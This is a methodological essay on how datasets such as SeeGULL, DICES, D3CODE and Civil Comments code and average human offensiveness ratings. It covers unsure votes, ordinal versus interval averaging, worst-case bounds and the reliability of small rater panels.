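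More people object to E than to F at every level of severity, and the ordinary average of E's codes is higher, at 1.94 against 1.38. Yet the average reaction to E is weaker, because some of the people who answer "not offensive" are so far below the first boundary that they outweigh the people who were badly offended. There seems to be no good reason for one person's extreme indifference to cancel another person's hurt, so the ordinary average ranks these two words more sensibly.

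### Lost statistical power

Even when averaging doesn't reverse a result, it can make a real difference harder to detect. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured this loss for studies that compare two text-generating systems. They fitted ordinal models to existing human ratings of qualities such as fluency and naturalness. From those models, they generated artificial ratings with a known difference between the systems, then measured each analysis method's statistical power, which is the proportion of times it found the difference.

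Howcroft and Rieser ran 100 artificial experiments for each combination of ratings per text (3 or 10), texts per system (50, 100 or 500), size of the difference and amount of disagreement. The ordinal model was always more likely to find the difference than a linear model, which treats the codes as measurements. With 50 texts, it was about as likely to find the difference as the linear model was with 100. The ordinal model's advantage was largest when the difference was small and raters disagreed a lot, and nearly vanished when disagreement was extremely low.

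In the real datasets, 9 of the 12 differences they could estimate were smaller than three quarters of the average distance between neighbouring boundaries. They found that a study of typical size, with 100 texts and three ratings each, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size only if it used an ordinal model or disagreement was low.

The simulation somewhat favours the ordinal model, because an ordinal model produced the artificial data. If real raters behave differently, the advantage could be smaller. With only 100 experiments per setting, the estimates of power are also uncertain by several percentage points. But a gap as large as the one between 50 and 100 texts is unlikely to be due to chance, and it would matter to anyone paying for the ratings.

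### The defence of ordinary averages

*Ordinal Models Likert Scale Data* (2019) names Carifio and Perla (2008), Norman (2010) and Harpe (2015) among those who recommend standard methods for Likert scale data. Norman mainly argues that these methods are robust, meaning they usually give the right answer even when the data break their assumptions.

We can expect this in large samples because an average of many independent ratings varies from sample to sample in roughly a bell curve, even though each rating can take only a few values. A t test relies on the behaviour of the averages, so it can work well with data that look nothing like a bell curve.

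Zimmerman, in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, found that for many skewed distributions, false alarms become substantially more common when one group's scores vary more than the other's, even if the groups are equally large. Switching to a rank-based test didn't prevent this.

The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. In the example above, the average codes for words A and B do differ, and a t test with enough ratings will correctly detect that difference. The result is a false alarm only for someone who wants to know about the reactions behind the codes, and more data will not correct it.

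### How often the choice changes the conclusion

Nobody seems to know how often averaging leads researchers to the wrong conclusion in practice, as *Ordinal Models* concedes, though it suggests that the rate varies with the kind of data. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) cites work by Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017) on surveys of well-being, where linear and ordinal analyses can look alike but changing the numbers assigned to the answers can overturn many of the conclusions.

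Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, ask instead when any single summary, whether a mean or a median, can represent a difference between two groups. They imagine asking Marines and college students how often they feel sad. In one scenario, the students are sadder by both mean and median, but 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with only 20% of the students.

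To detect such cases, Schnuerch and colleagues compare four descriptions of the data: the two groups answer identically, one differs from the other by a constant shift, one is higher at every level of the scale, or the groups have no consistent order. The third is stochastic dominance, which makes a ranking hold under every increasing coding. They then calculate how well each description predicts the answers.

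The method was applied to three real comparisons. Opinions of a US immigration ban moved in a consistent direction between two survey waves, and opinions of an oil pipeline probably didn't change. In the third comparison, more than 11,000 Americans rated how Donald Trump and their state officials had responded to Covid-19, and neither rated consistently higher. Trump received more "excellent" ratings than state officials (24% against 21%) but also far more "poor" ones (32% against 8%).

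Splitting the answers by party explained the pattern, since 47% of Republicans but only 4% of Democrats rated Trump "excellent". Schnuerch and colleagues chose their three comparisons as illustrations, so the one failure among them doesn't estimate how often summaries mislead. The Covid example does show that, with thousands of answers, a researcher can find the two camps behind a misleading average. Three ratings are too few to tell whether a profile such as (−1, −1, 4) reflects two camps or one careless answer.

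### Large samples and single items

Averaging is easiest to defend for comparisons that rest on many ratings, and much harder to defend for the score of one word. An average of only three ratings has a large random error and does not follow anything like a bell curve.

The defence also applies mainly to questionnaires that combine several questions. Syiem and Velloso report that researchers still disagree about whether they may treat those combined scores as measurements, but broadly agree that they shouldn't treat answers to a single question that way. An offensiveness panel provides only answers to a single question. Averaging over three people reduces the influence of each person's quirks, but it can't correct the distances between the labels, because everyone's answers use the same codes.

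Liddell and Kruschke's alternative, an ordinal model, doesn't work for a single item in isolation either. It requires estimating where the boundaries between the labels lie and how much reactions vary, and three answers contain far too little information for that. The model has to be fitted to ratings of many items, so that information about the labels from one word's ratings can be used to interpret another's.

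Country averages fall between these cases. Singapore's 414 ratings would be a reasonable sample if they were independent, but ratings from the same person reflect that person's habits, and an attribute's ratings count again in every stereotype that uses it. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 414, and how much smaller depends on how many raters took part and how often attributes recur. Albania's average has the same problem, with only 99 ratings.

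## What to do with unsure votes

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every rater chooses an offensiveness label. Raters can't always do that, so many datasets let them answer "unsure", "hard to say" or "I do not understand". These answers have no obvious place on a scale from harmless to extremely offensive, so researchers have to decide how to handle them before calculating a score. With three raters, one unsure vote is a third of the answers, and the decision can change the mean score by more than a point.

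### What raters mean by "unsure"

Some raters don't understand the item. Someone who has never come across a slang word can't judge how insulting it is, so they have no hidden opinion for a researcher to recover.

Other raters understand the words but want to know who used them, and about whom. The *Research* page of Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online discussion, describes a study in which context made some posts seem more toxic and others less. A significant subset of the labels could flip when raters didn't see the context.

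A rater can also vote "unsure" because they are torn between two labels. Someone who hesitates between "moderately" and "extremely" offensive has no doubt that the word is offensive, but an unsure vote doesn't record this. Some people also choose "unsure" to avoid the question, perhaps because they are tired or don't want to think about an unpleasant phrase.

A few projects give raters separate answers for some of these cases. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which checked safety labels in 11 languages, let participants answer "unsure" or skip an item, so nobody had to claim uncertainty to get past a disturbing text. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) told raters to use "I'm not sure" for comments whose toxicity depended on context, and gave them a separate checkbox for comments they couldn't understand. In DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations,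 Aroyo and colleagues asked raters whether the conversation was comprehensible and the topic familiar before asking about safety.

SeeGULL has a single "unsure" answer for all of these cases. In the multilingual set, Bhutani and colleagues define it as being unsure whether the attribute is offensive. Raters had to justify the answer, so their reasons could show which kind of doubt they had, but the published profiles contain only a 0.

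In the separate task about whether a stereotype exists, "unsure" has another meaning. Bhutani and colleagues told raters to use it when they lacked full confidence and also when an association was factual, so a rater who is certain that an association is a fact would answer "unsure". For the English SeeGULL, Jha and colleagues put factual associations, such as (Irish, Ireland), under "non-stereotypical". The share of unsure votes in this task is therefore not comparable between the two datasets.

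The difference doesn't affect which pairs the datasets include, because both projects count only the votes for "stereotype", so an unsure vote has the same effect as a vote for "non-stereotype". Jha and colleagues report one pair, "practical" as a description of Iraqis, on which the three raters from the region split between "stereotype", "non-stereotype" and "unsure". The pair would fail a threshold of two votes, but it would have passed if the unsure rater had chosen "stereotype".

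### Unsure as a point on the scale

SeeGULL codes "unsure" as 0, halfway between "not offensive" at −1 and "slightly offensive" at 1. This is reasonable if "unsure" means that a rater can't decide whether a word is offensive at all and is equally inclined towards the two mildest labels, because 0 is the average of those labels' codes.

The same code is far too low for a rater torn between "moderately" and "extremely", since the codes for those answers average 3.5. It is arbitrary for a rater who doesn't know the word.

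Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, also placed "unsure" just above "not offensive". They collected stereotypes from 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa through telephone interviews of up to 15 minutes. Each respondent named stereotypes that they knew from their society and rated how offensive each one was:

| Answer in SAFARI | Score |
|---|---|
| Not offensive at all | 1 |
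| Unsure | 2 |
| Slightly offensive | 3 |
| Somewhat offensive | 4 |
| Extremely offensive | 5 |

Subtracting 2 from SAFARI's four lowest scores gives SeeGULL's codes for the same answers, but SAFARI's numbering is easier to misread. The paper's main text describes a five-point scale from "not offensive" to "extremely offensive", and only the appendix shows that a 2 means "unsure". A reader could easily mistake a 2 in the data for mild offence.

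In SAFARI, only the person who supplied a stereotype rated it, so dropping an unsure vote leaves that stereotype with no score. Keeping unsure votes, which are coded as 2, can still distort averages over several stereotypes. If respondents rate two stereotypes "extremely offensive" and are unsure about two others, the average is 3.5, between "slightly" and "somewhat", compared with 5 if the unsure votes are dropped.

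Other researchers put "unsure" in the middle of a scale. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the DICES ratings with 0 for safe, 1 for unsure and 2 for unsafe, which they describe as ordinal values. In a model that uses only the order of the answers, the distance between 0 and 1 doesn't matter, but an unsure vote still counts as evidence of more danger than "safe" and less than "unsafe". That suits a rater who is weighing the two, but not one who couldn't follow the conversation.

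The "maybe" in Social Bias Frames, which counts as half a vote for "offensive", has the same effect. *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz et al., 2023) used a three-point scale without an unsure answer. Three raters judged each of 5,000 AI-generated texts to be "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" stereotyping or demeaning. A rater who couldn't decide may well have chosen "somewhat", and that vote would look the same in the data as one from a rater who was confident that the text was mildly demeaning.

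Researchers now give similar scales to language models. One prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as labellers of online comments, lists the answers as "Not toxic", "Hard to say", "Toxic" and "Very toxic", in that order. "Hard to say" expresses doubt, but its position between "Not toxic" and "Toxic" suggests mild toxicity.

### How a code of 0 changes the mean

Suppose that *u* of a panel's *n* raters are unsure and that the other raters' codes have a mean of *m*. Those other codes add up to *m*(*n* − *u*), and the unsure votes add nothing to the total. The researcher still divides by *n*, so the score is

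*m*(*n* − *u*)/*n*.

In a panel of three, one unsure vote makes the score two thirds of *m*, and two make it one third. This moves the score towards 0 whether *m* is positive or negative. On SeeGULL's scale, offensive words therefore look milder and harmless words look slightly more offensive.

For any other code *c*, the score is *m* + (*u*/*n*)(*c* − *m*). Each unsure vote moves the score towards *c*, and moves it more when *c* is further from the other raters' mean, *m*. The score stays the same only if *c* equals *m*, which has the same effect as dropping the unsure votes.

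The table applies five treatments to three profiles, using SeeGULL's codes for the other answers:

| Treatment of the unsure vote | (−1, −1, unsure) | (3, 3, unsure) | (4, 4, unsure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as "not offensive" (−1) | −1.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Code it as 0, as in SeeGULL | −0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Code it as 1.5, the middle of the range | −0.17 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| Drop it | −1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
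| Count it as "extremely offensive" (4) | 0.67 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

Two raters called the item in the middle column "moderately offensive", and nobody chose a milder label. In SeeGULL it would score 2.00, the same as an item that all three raters called "somewhat offensive". Both raters who judged the item in the last column chose the strongest label, but it would score 2.67, below an item that all three called "moderately offensive".

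The profile in the first column, (0, −1, −1), is a real case from Jha and colleagues, who give its mean as −0.66 (truncated, not rounded). Both raters who chose a label found the item inoffensive, but it ranks above every item that all three raters found inoffensive. An item about which all three raters were unsure would rank higher still, at 0.

Only one of the more than 60 examples in that table has an unsure vote on offensiveness. Jha and colleagues picked the examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common unsure votes are in the whole dataset. If unsure votes are equally rare there, how they are coded will have little effect on averages over many items but a large effect on the scores of the few items that have them.

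Readers with the individual ratings can remove the unsure votes from the mean. In SeeGULL, only "unsure" is coded as 0, so they can count the unsure votes and multiply the published mean by *n*/(*n* − *u*), where *n* is the total number of votes and *u* is the number of unsure votes. Readers who have only the mean can't do this, because they can't tell whether it includes an unsure vote.

### Counting unsure votes as harmless

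Civil Comments is a collection of about two million comments from a commenting platform that has shut down. Usually up to ten people, but sometimes more, rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that "very toxic" and "toxic" are coded as 1, and "hard to say" and "not toxic" as 0. Their average is the share of raters who called the comment toxic or very toxic.

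"Hard to say" therefore counts as "not toxic". If five raters call a comment "toxic" and five answer "hard to say", it scores 0.5, the same as if the second five had answered "not toxic", even though nobody gave that answer.

These scores also affected which comments went into D3CODE, the 21-country dataset. Davani and colleagues wanted comments that people disagree about, so they drew half of their sample mainly from comments with toxicity scores near 0.5, some of them from Civil Comments. They took a score of 0.5 to mean maximum disagreement, but a comment may instead get that score because many raters were unsure.

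Goyal and colleagues instead scored "unsure" as 0, with −2 for "very toxic", −1 for "toxic" and 1 for "not toxic", and counted a comment as toxic if its mean score was below 0. They used 25,500 comments from the same collection. Each comment got five ratings from African American raters, five from LGBTQ raters and five from raters who were neither.

On this scale, coding "unsure" as 0 never changes a panel's verdict if at least one rater chose another answer, because adding zeros brings the mean closer to 0 but can't change its sign. An unsure vote favours neither side, whereas in Civil Comments it favours "not toxic".

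The two methods can label the same comment differently. Suppose two of five raters call a comment toxic, one calls it not toxic and two are unsure. The codes used by Goyal and colleagues give a mean of −0.2, so the comment counts as toxic. The Civil Comments coding gives a toxic share of 40%, so a majority rule would label the comment not toxic.

Unsure votes can still affect the group comparisons in Goyal and colleagues' study, which defined high disagreement as a difference of at least 1 between two groups' means. If one group is unanimous that a comment is not toxic, while in the other group one rater calls it toxic, one calls it not toxic and three are unsure, the means are 1 and 0, just enough for high disagreement. If one of the unsure raters had said "not toxic" instead, the difference would be 0.8 and the comment would no longer qualify.

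### Keeping unsure votes separate

In DICES, Aroyo and colleagues treat a rater's verdict on a conversation as unsafe if the rater gave at least one "yes", and as unsure if the rater gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure". They don't count unsure verdicts as unsafe.

The rule can hide many doubts, or let a single doubt determine the verdict. If a rater answers "yes" to one question and is unsure about the other 15, the verdict is "unsafe" and doesn't show the doubts. If a rater is unsure about only one question, such as whether a claim is misinformation, and answers "no" to the other 15, the verdict for the whole conversation is "unsure".

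In DICES-350, just over 60% of the verdicts are safe, 33% are unsafe and 6% are unsure. A cautious developer could count the unsure verdicts as unsafe, which would raise the unsafe share to about 39%. Dropping them instead would raise it to about 35%.

Homan and colleagues describe one conversation that 61 raters called unsafe and 35 called safe, while 8 were unsure. The share who found it unsafe is 59% if the unsure votes count as safe, 64% if they are left out, and 66% if they count as unsafe, so it is a majority in each case. If three raters each gave a different answer, the same treatments would give 33%, 50% and 67%.

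A researcher can report unsure votes as a separate category and let readers decide how to treat them. *How I Aligned Your Model* does this for 600 judgements of safety labels, and keeps "unsure" and "skip" in the total when calculating percentages. If 8 of 10 people endorse a label, one rejects it and one is unsure, this method gives 80% endorsement. Leaving out the unsure person would give 89%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so readers need to know which total the researcher used.

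Unsure votes also affect agreement statistics. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of when AI systems should intervene in unsafe requests, kept "uncertain" as a category when comparing annotators. The annotators agreed on 93.3% of 54,440 judgements about whether a safety check was relevant. Under this method, two annotators who both answer "uncertain" count as agreeing, so a high figure can include shared doubt. Removing the uncertain answers would exclude that doubt, but it would also remove many of the difficult cases and could make the annotators look more consistent than they are.

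### When dropping unsure votes is harmless

Davani and colleagues gave D3CODE raters a separate option, "I do not understand this message", and removed those answers from their later analyses. This option is narrower than "unsure", because a rater who understood a comment but couldn't choose between two labels still had to pick one.

Whether dropping such answers biases the result depends on why they are missing. Statisticians usually distinguish three situations, based on work by the statistician Donald Rubin in 1976.

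Data are "missing completely at random" when the chance of a missing answer doesn't depend on the item, the rater or the rating the rater would have given. For example, a technical fault might delete one answer in a hundred at random. Dropping the missing answers then shrinks the panel but doesn't bias the mean.

Data are "missing at random" when the chance of a missing answer depends only on things the researcher has recorded. For example, older raters might choose "unsure" more often, but among raters of the same age, that choice is unrelated to how offensive they would have found the item. Dropping the unsure votes then doesn't bias the average within an age group. The overall average may be wrong because it gives older raters too little weight, but the researcher can correct the weights.

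Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a rating is missing depends on the rating itself, even after accounting for the recorded facts. For example, 60 of 100 raters might find a word not offensive and 40 find it slightly offensive, but half of those 40 answer "unsure". With SeeGULL's codes, all 100 ratings would average −0.20. Dropping the unsure votes gives −0.50, and coding them as 0 gives −0.40. More raters wouldn't help, because a similar share would still answer "unsure".

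Some groups of raters in D3CODE were more likely than others to say that they didn't understand a comment, so its answers are not missing completely at random. On average, women said this about 5% of the comments and men about 3%. The figure was 5% for raters aged 50 or over and 4% for younger ones. By region, it was 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe, but only 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that Davani and colleagues call the Sinosphere. Each person rated 40 comments, so raters in the first three regions didn't understand two or three comments on average, and those in the other two about one.

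Poor English probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the rates are highest in regions with many native speakers. Raters there may have been more willing to admit that they didn't understand a comment, while raters elsewhere guessed. If so, the ratings from regions with few missing answers would include more guesses.

The regional differences alone would rarely change an average by much. If 50 raters in one region give a comment an average of 2 out of 5 and 50 in another region give it an average of 4, the overall average is 3.00. If 6% of the first group and 2% of the second drop out for reasons unrelated to their ratings, the average becomes 3.02. The average could shift more if a comment confuses raters in one region in particular. If half of the first group didn't understand it and dropped out, the average would be 3.33. Giving each region equal weight would bring it back to 3.00.

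This reasoning assumes that anyone who left an answer missing could have given a rating. That makes sense for someone who was tired or torn between two labels, but less so for someone who didn't know the word and so had no rating to give. Dropping the votes of people who didn't know the word is reasonable as long as the researcher describes the score as the view of people who understood the item.

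Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether answers are missing at random, because that depends on the labels the unsure raters would have chosen. They can collect some of those labels by asking a random sample of unsure raters to choose one anyway. If these choices resemble those of the other raters, dropping the remaining unsure votes is easier to defend.

### Worst-case bounds

When researchers don't know why answers are missing, they can calculate the lowest and highest results that the missing answers allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys and other incomplete data. It assumes only that each missing answer would have been somewhere on the scale.

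For (3, 3, unsure), the lowest possible third rating is −1, which gives a mean of 1.67, and the highest is 4, which gives 3.33. This range includes both SeeGULL's score of 2.00, which counts the unsure vote as 0, and the score of 3.00 without the unsure vote. For (unsure, −1, −1), the range is −1.00 to 0.67. The two ranges don't overlap, so the item with two "moderately offensive" ratings would score higher however the unsure raters had voted. But (3, 3, unsure) can't be ranked against (2, 2, 2), whose mean of 2.00 falls between 1.67 and 3.33.

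The width of the range is the share of unsure votes multiplied by the length of the scale. SeeGULL's scale has a length of 5, so one unsure vote in a panel of three gives a width of 1.67. One unsure vote among 24, the minimum number of labels per comment in D3CODE, would give a width of 0.21 on the same scale.

The bounds also help in comparing countries. When "unsure" is coded as 0, changing every unsure vote to −1 lowers the mean by the share of unsure votes, and changing them all to 4 raises it by four times that share. If 1% of a country's ratings were unsure, its average could be up to 0.01 too high or 0.04 too low. That is enough to reverse the order of Algeria and Israel, whose averages are 0.01 apart, but far too little to bring Singapore close to Albania.

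Many researchers find worst-case bounds too wide to be useful, and the extreme cases are often implausible, such as every unsure rater secretly finding a word extremely offensive. Manski adds assumptions one at a time and shows how much each one narrows the range. If we assume that the unsure rater in (3, 3, unsure) was deciding between "not" and "slightly" offensive, as SeeGULL's instructions might suggest, the bounds become 1.67 and 2.33. If we assume only that this rater would not have scored the word higher than the other two did, the bounds are 1.67 and 3.00. Readers who reject an assumption can go back to the wider range.

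The bounds cover only the missing answers. They don't allow for the possibility that three other raters would have given different ratings.

### Whether to offer "unsure" at all

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to offer a "don't know" or "no opinion" answer. Supporters expect it to stop people from inventing opinions, while critics expect it to attract people who have an opinion but don't want to put in the effort to work it out.

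Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested these expectations in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in three household surveys. The experiments compared people who were offered a "no opinion" option with people who were asked the same question without it. People were most likely to choose the option if they had less education, if they put little effort into their answers, or if the question came late in the survey. They also chose it more often when answering privately than when answering aloud.

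If offering a "no opinion" option had mainly removed invented opinions, the remaining answers should have been better. Krosnick and colleagues measured quality by how consistent people's answers were over time and how they responded to a change in the question. Leaving out the option didn't make the answers worse by these measures, which suggests that many people who choose "no opinion" could have given a meaningful answer.

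The experiments concerned political and social attitudes, and most people can form some view on a policy once an interviewer describes it. Nobody can rate the offensiveness of a word they don't know, so the findings are more relevant to raters who are tired or hesitant. The findings suggest that unsure votes may become more common towards the end of a long task, such as the 350 conversations each DICES-350 rater judged. Showing each rater the items in a different random order would keep the same items from always coming last.

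SeeGULL requires unsure raters to give a reason, which probably discourages some raters from choosing unsure to save effort. But it could also lead raters who are unsure to choose "slightly offensive", because that is quicker than writing an explanation. SAFARI's respondents spoke to an interviewer, and the 2002 results suggest that this would reduce unsure votes. They could also decline any question.

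Unsure raters remain unsure when the "unsure" option is removed. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked people who had chosen the midpoint of a scale, such as "neither agree nor disagree", whether they held a neutral position or had no opinion on the issue. The great majority had no opinion. Moving their answers from the midpoint to "don't know" significantly changed both the descriptive results and the statistical models.

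Sturgis and colleagues call these answers "face-saving don't knows". People who said they were interested in the subject were the most likely to give them, so laziness doesn't seem to be the explanation. People who feel they should have an opinion may find it less embarrassing to choose the midpoint than to admit they don't have one. Offensiveness raters could behave similarly, especially if they work for a vendor and worry that unsure votes will look like poor work.

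Placing "unsure" between "safe" and "unsafe", or coding "maybe" as half a vote, is a problem because it combines doubt with a moderate judgement, even when raters have already told the two apart. Sturgis and colleagues, by contrast, had to ask a second question to separate neutral people from those without an opinion.

A second question would also help in offensiveness panels. Raters who answer "unsure" could say whether they don't know the word, need more context or can't choose between labels. Those who can't choose could name the labels they are considering. If the unsure rater in (3, 3, unsure) named "moderately" and "extremely" offensive, the possible range for the average would narrow from 1.67–3.33 to 3.00–3.33, which would rule out SeeGULL's score of 2.00.

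## How much error three ratings leave

Even when all three raters choose a label, three other people might have given the same word a different score. The likely size of the difference depends on how much raters disagree, and on whether they disagree about particular words or differ in how harshly they rate everything.

### Item level, severity and residual

A standard statistical model treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, an item level, rater severity and a residual. The item level is the difference between the average the item would get from all eligible raters and the overall average. Rater severity is a person's lasting tendency to rate higher or lower than others. The residual is whatever the item level and severity don't explain.

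Suppose the ratings in a dataset average 0.5 on SeeGULL's scale, and all eligible raters would give a certain word an average of 1.7. The word's item level is then 1.2. We would expect a rating of 2.1 from a rater whose ratings average 0.4 points higher than other people's. If that rater chooses "moderately offensive", which is coded 3, the residual is 0.9.

A residual can come from a slip of the mouse or from a rater's painful history with a word. It also includes the rounding from fitting a reaction into one of five labels. If each rater judges each item only once, a researcher can't separate these causes. Asking some raters to judge the same items again a few weeks later would help, because they would mostly repeat their settled opinions but not their slips.

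Each part has a variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of individual ratings. Single-rater reliability is the item levels' share of this total. A reliability of 0.30 means that differences between items account for 30% of the variance, and severity and residuals for the other 70%.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

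Now suppose that each item gets its own random panel of *n* raters. Averaging their ratings leaves the variance of the item levels as it was and divides the rest by *n*. Set the variance of individual ratings to 1, and write *ρ* for single-rater reliability. The item levels then contribute *ρ* to the variance of the mean scores, and severity and residuals contribute (1 − *ρ*)/*n*. The reliability of the mean score is therefore

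*ρ* / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*) = *nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.90/1.60, or 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3.0/3.7, or 0.81.

| Single-rater reliability | 3 raters | 10 raters | 24 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
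| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

A reliability of 0.56 means that if new panels of three rated the same words, the old and new scores would correlate at about 0.56. If the words' true offensiveness levels and the rating errors both follow bell curves, panels of three would put two randomly chosen words in the wrong order about 23% of the time, compared with 32% for single raters and 14% for panels of ten.

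The error is also large in scale points. If individual ratings on SeeGULL's scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.30, the mean of three ratings has a standard error of 0.72, which is the typical distance between a panel's mean and the mean that all eligible raters would give. A word that all eligible raters would give a mean of 1.7 could easily score 1.00 or 2.33 from a panel of three.

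Readers can't judge this error from how well one panel agrees. If 70% of people find a word harmless and 30% find it extremely offensive, a random panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time, and nearly all of those unanimous panels will call the word harmless. When they do, the word's profile is (−1, −1, −1), the same as for a word that offends nobody.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

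Expertise and shared training don't guarantee high reliability. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Four language models had each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, then separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

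| Quality | One rater | Three raters | Ten raters (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 0.66 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 0.70 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.72 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.77 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.79 |
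| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.81 |

The three-rater figures match the Spearman–Brown formula for *n* = 3, apart from rounding. The last column applies the same formula to ten raters, assuming that the other seven would be psychiatrists much like these three. Jafari and colleagues use a benchmark that counts reliability of 0.60 or higher as good, and no quality reaches that level with three raters.

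Much of the disagreement came from differences in how harshly the raters scored. The "Boundaries" scale measured how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, rater A, gave an average of 3.82 and rater C gave 2.13, a gap of 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that rater A had given a 4.

In interviews afterwards, rater C said a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

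Jafari and colleagues argue that such disagreement comes from the raters' principles, not from noise. They say rater A put avoiding harm first, rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and rater C stressed cultural context. Averaging a 2 and a 4 produces a 3, a score neither psychiatrist believes is right. They doubt that more training would solve this, because raters might just learn to conform.

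The boundaries scores support the argument well, because rater C's stated rule explains nearly all of that rater's low scores. But the rule also suggests that the psychiatrists were answering different questions. Clear instructions on whether an explicit reminder was necessary could have removed much of the gap in scores, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about good care.

The evidence is weaker for the other qualities. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only after giving them, and nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

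The paper also contradicts itself on the two harm scales. Its methods section gives 5 as the best score on every scale, but its results section treats a high harm score as meaning more harm. Rater C gave the highest harm scores, averaging over 4.7, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign of a consistently strict outlook. If 5 was the best score, rater C found the responses safer than the other raters did, and wasn't consistently strict. This reading seems more plausible, because otherwise rater C judged almost every response to be extremely harmful.

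Jafari and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. For boundaries it was −0.203, which they interpret as some raters scoring low where others scored high. But alpha can also be negative just because some raters are more severe than others. If one rater gives every response a 2 and another gives every response a 4, alpha is close to −1, even though neither rater has ranked any response above another.

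Disagreement also varied with the subject. Ratings differed from their average by about 0.60 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 for responses about ADHD. A single reliability figure for a whole dataset can therefore understate the error on its most serious items.

### Agreement about offensiveness

Raters of offensive language don't agree much better. In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues found that agreement among people from the same region ranged from 0.09 in the Sinosphere to 0.14 in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Agreement between people from different regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Recruiting raters from one region therefore removes only a small part of the disagreement.

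In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 people in the United States to rate 1,500 Reddit comments and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29. If we treat all these figures as rough estimates of single-rater reliability, a panel of three would have a reliability of 0.23 to 0.33 in D3CODE and 0.55 in Pei and Jurgens' data.

Both projects deliberately chose many borderline comments, which lowers reliability. Suppose severity and residuals have a combined variance of 1.4. If the item levels among borderline comments have a variance of 0.6, single-rater reliability is 0.30. Adding plainly harmless and plainly vicious comments might raise the variance of the item levels to 1.4, and reliability would rise to 0.50 even if the raters were no more careful.

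SeeGULL contains many words at the harmless end of the scale, so its overall reliability may be higher than D3CODE's. Anyone can estimate that reliability from the individual ratings that Jha and colleagues released. But a high figure might mostly reflect how easily raters tell "hardworking" from "terrorist", and would help little in comparing two words in the middle of the scale.

Averaging enough ratings can produce a useful score even when individual raters have low agreement. Pei and Jurgens collected an average of 8.7 ratings per comment, which gives their averages a reliability of 0.78 by the Spearman–Brown formula. These averages correlated at 0.67 with scores from an earlier project, whose raters compared comments with one another instead of using a five-point scale.

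Severity also differed between groups. On the same comments, people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults, and Black participants gave ratings about 0.29 points higher than white participants. Men and women didn't differ significantly. A panel of three can't represent all these groups, so its average severity depends partly on who was available.

### Why more items don't cure severity

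If the same three people rate every word in a language, their severity shifts all the scores by the same amount. This barely affects the ranking of the words, but it greatly affects the language's average, because rating more words doesn't remove the shift.

Write *S* for the variance of severity among potential raters and *E* for the variance of the residuals. If *n* people all rate the same *N* words, the error in the language's average has a variance of

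*S*/*n* + *E*/(*nN*).

Adding words shrinks the residual term but not the severity term. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points for severity and 1 point for residuals, the standard error of the average from three raters is 0.29 points with either 100 or 1,000 words.

When a different panel rates each language, the difference between the two average scores partly reflects how severe each panel is. With 1,000 words in each language, that difference has a standard error of 0.41. Even if the words were equally offensive to both populations, the gap would exceed 0.8 points in about one comparison in twenty. Such a gap would almost certainly be statistically significant in an ordinary test that treats the 3,000 ratings per language as independent.

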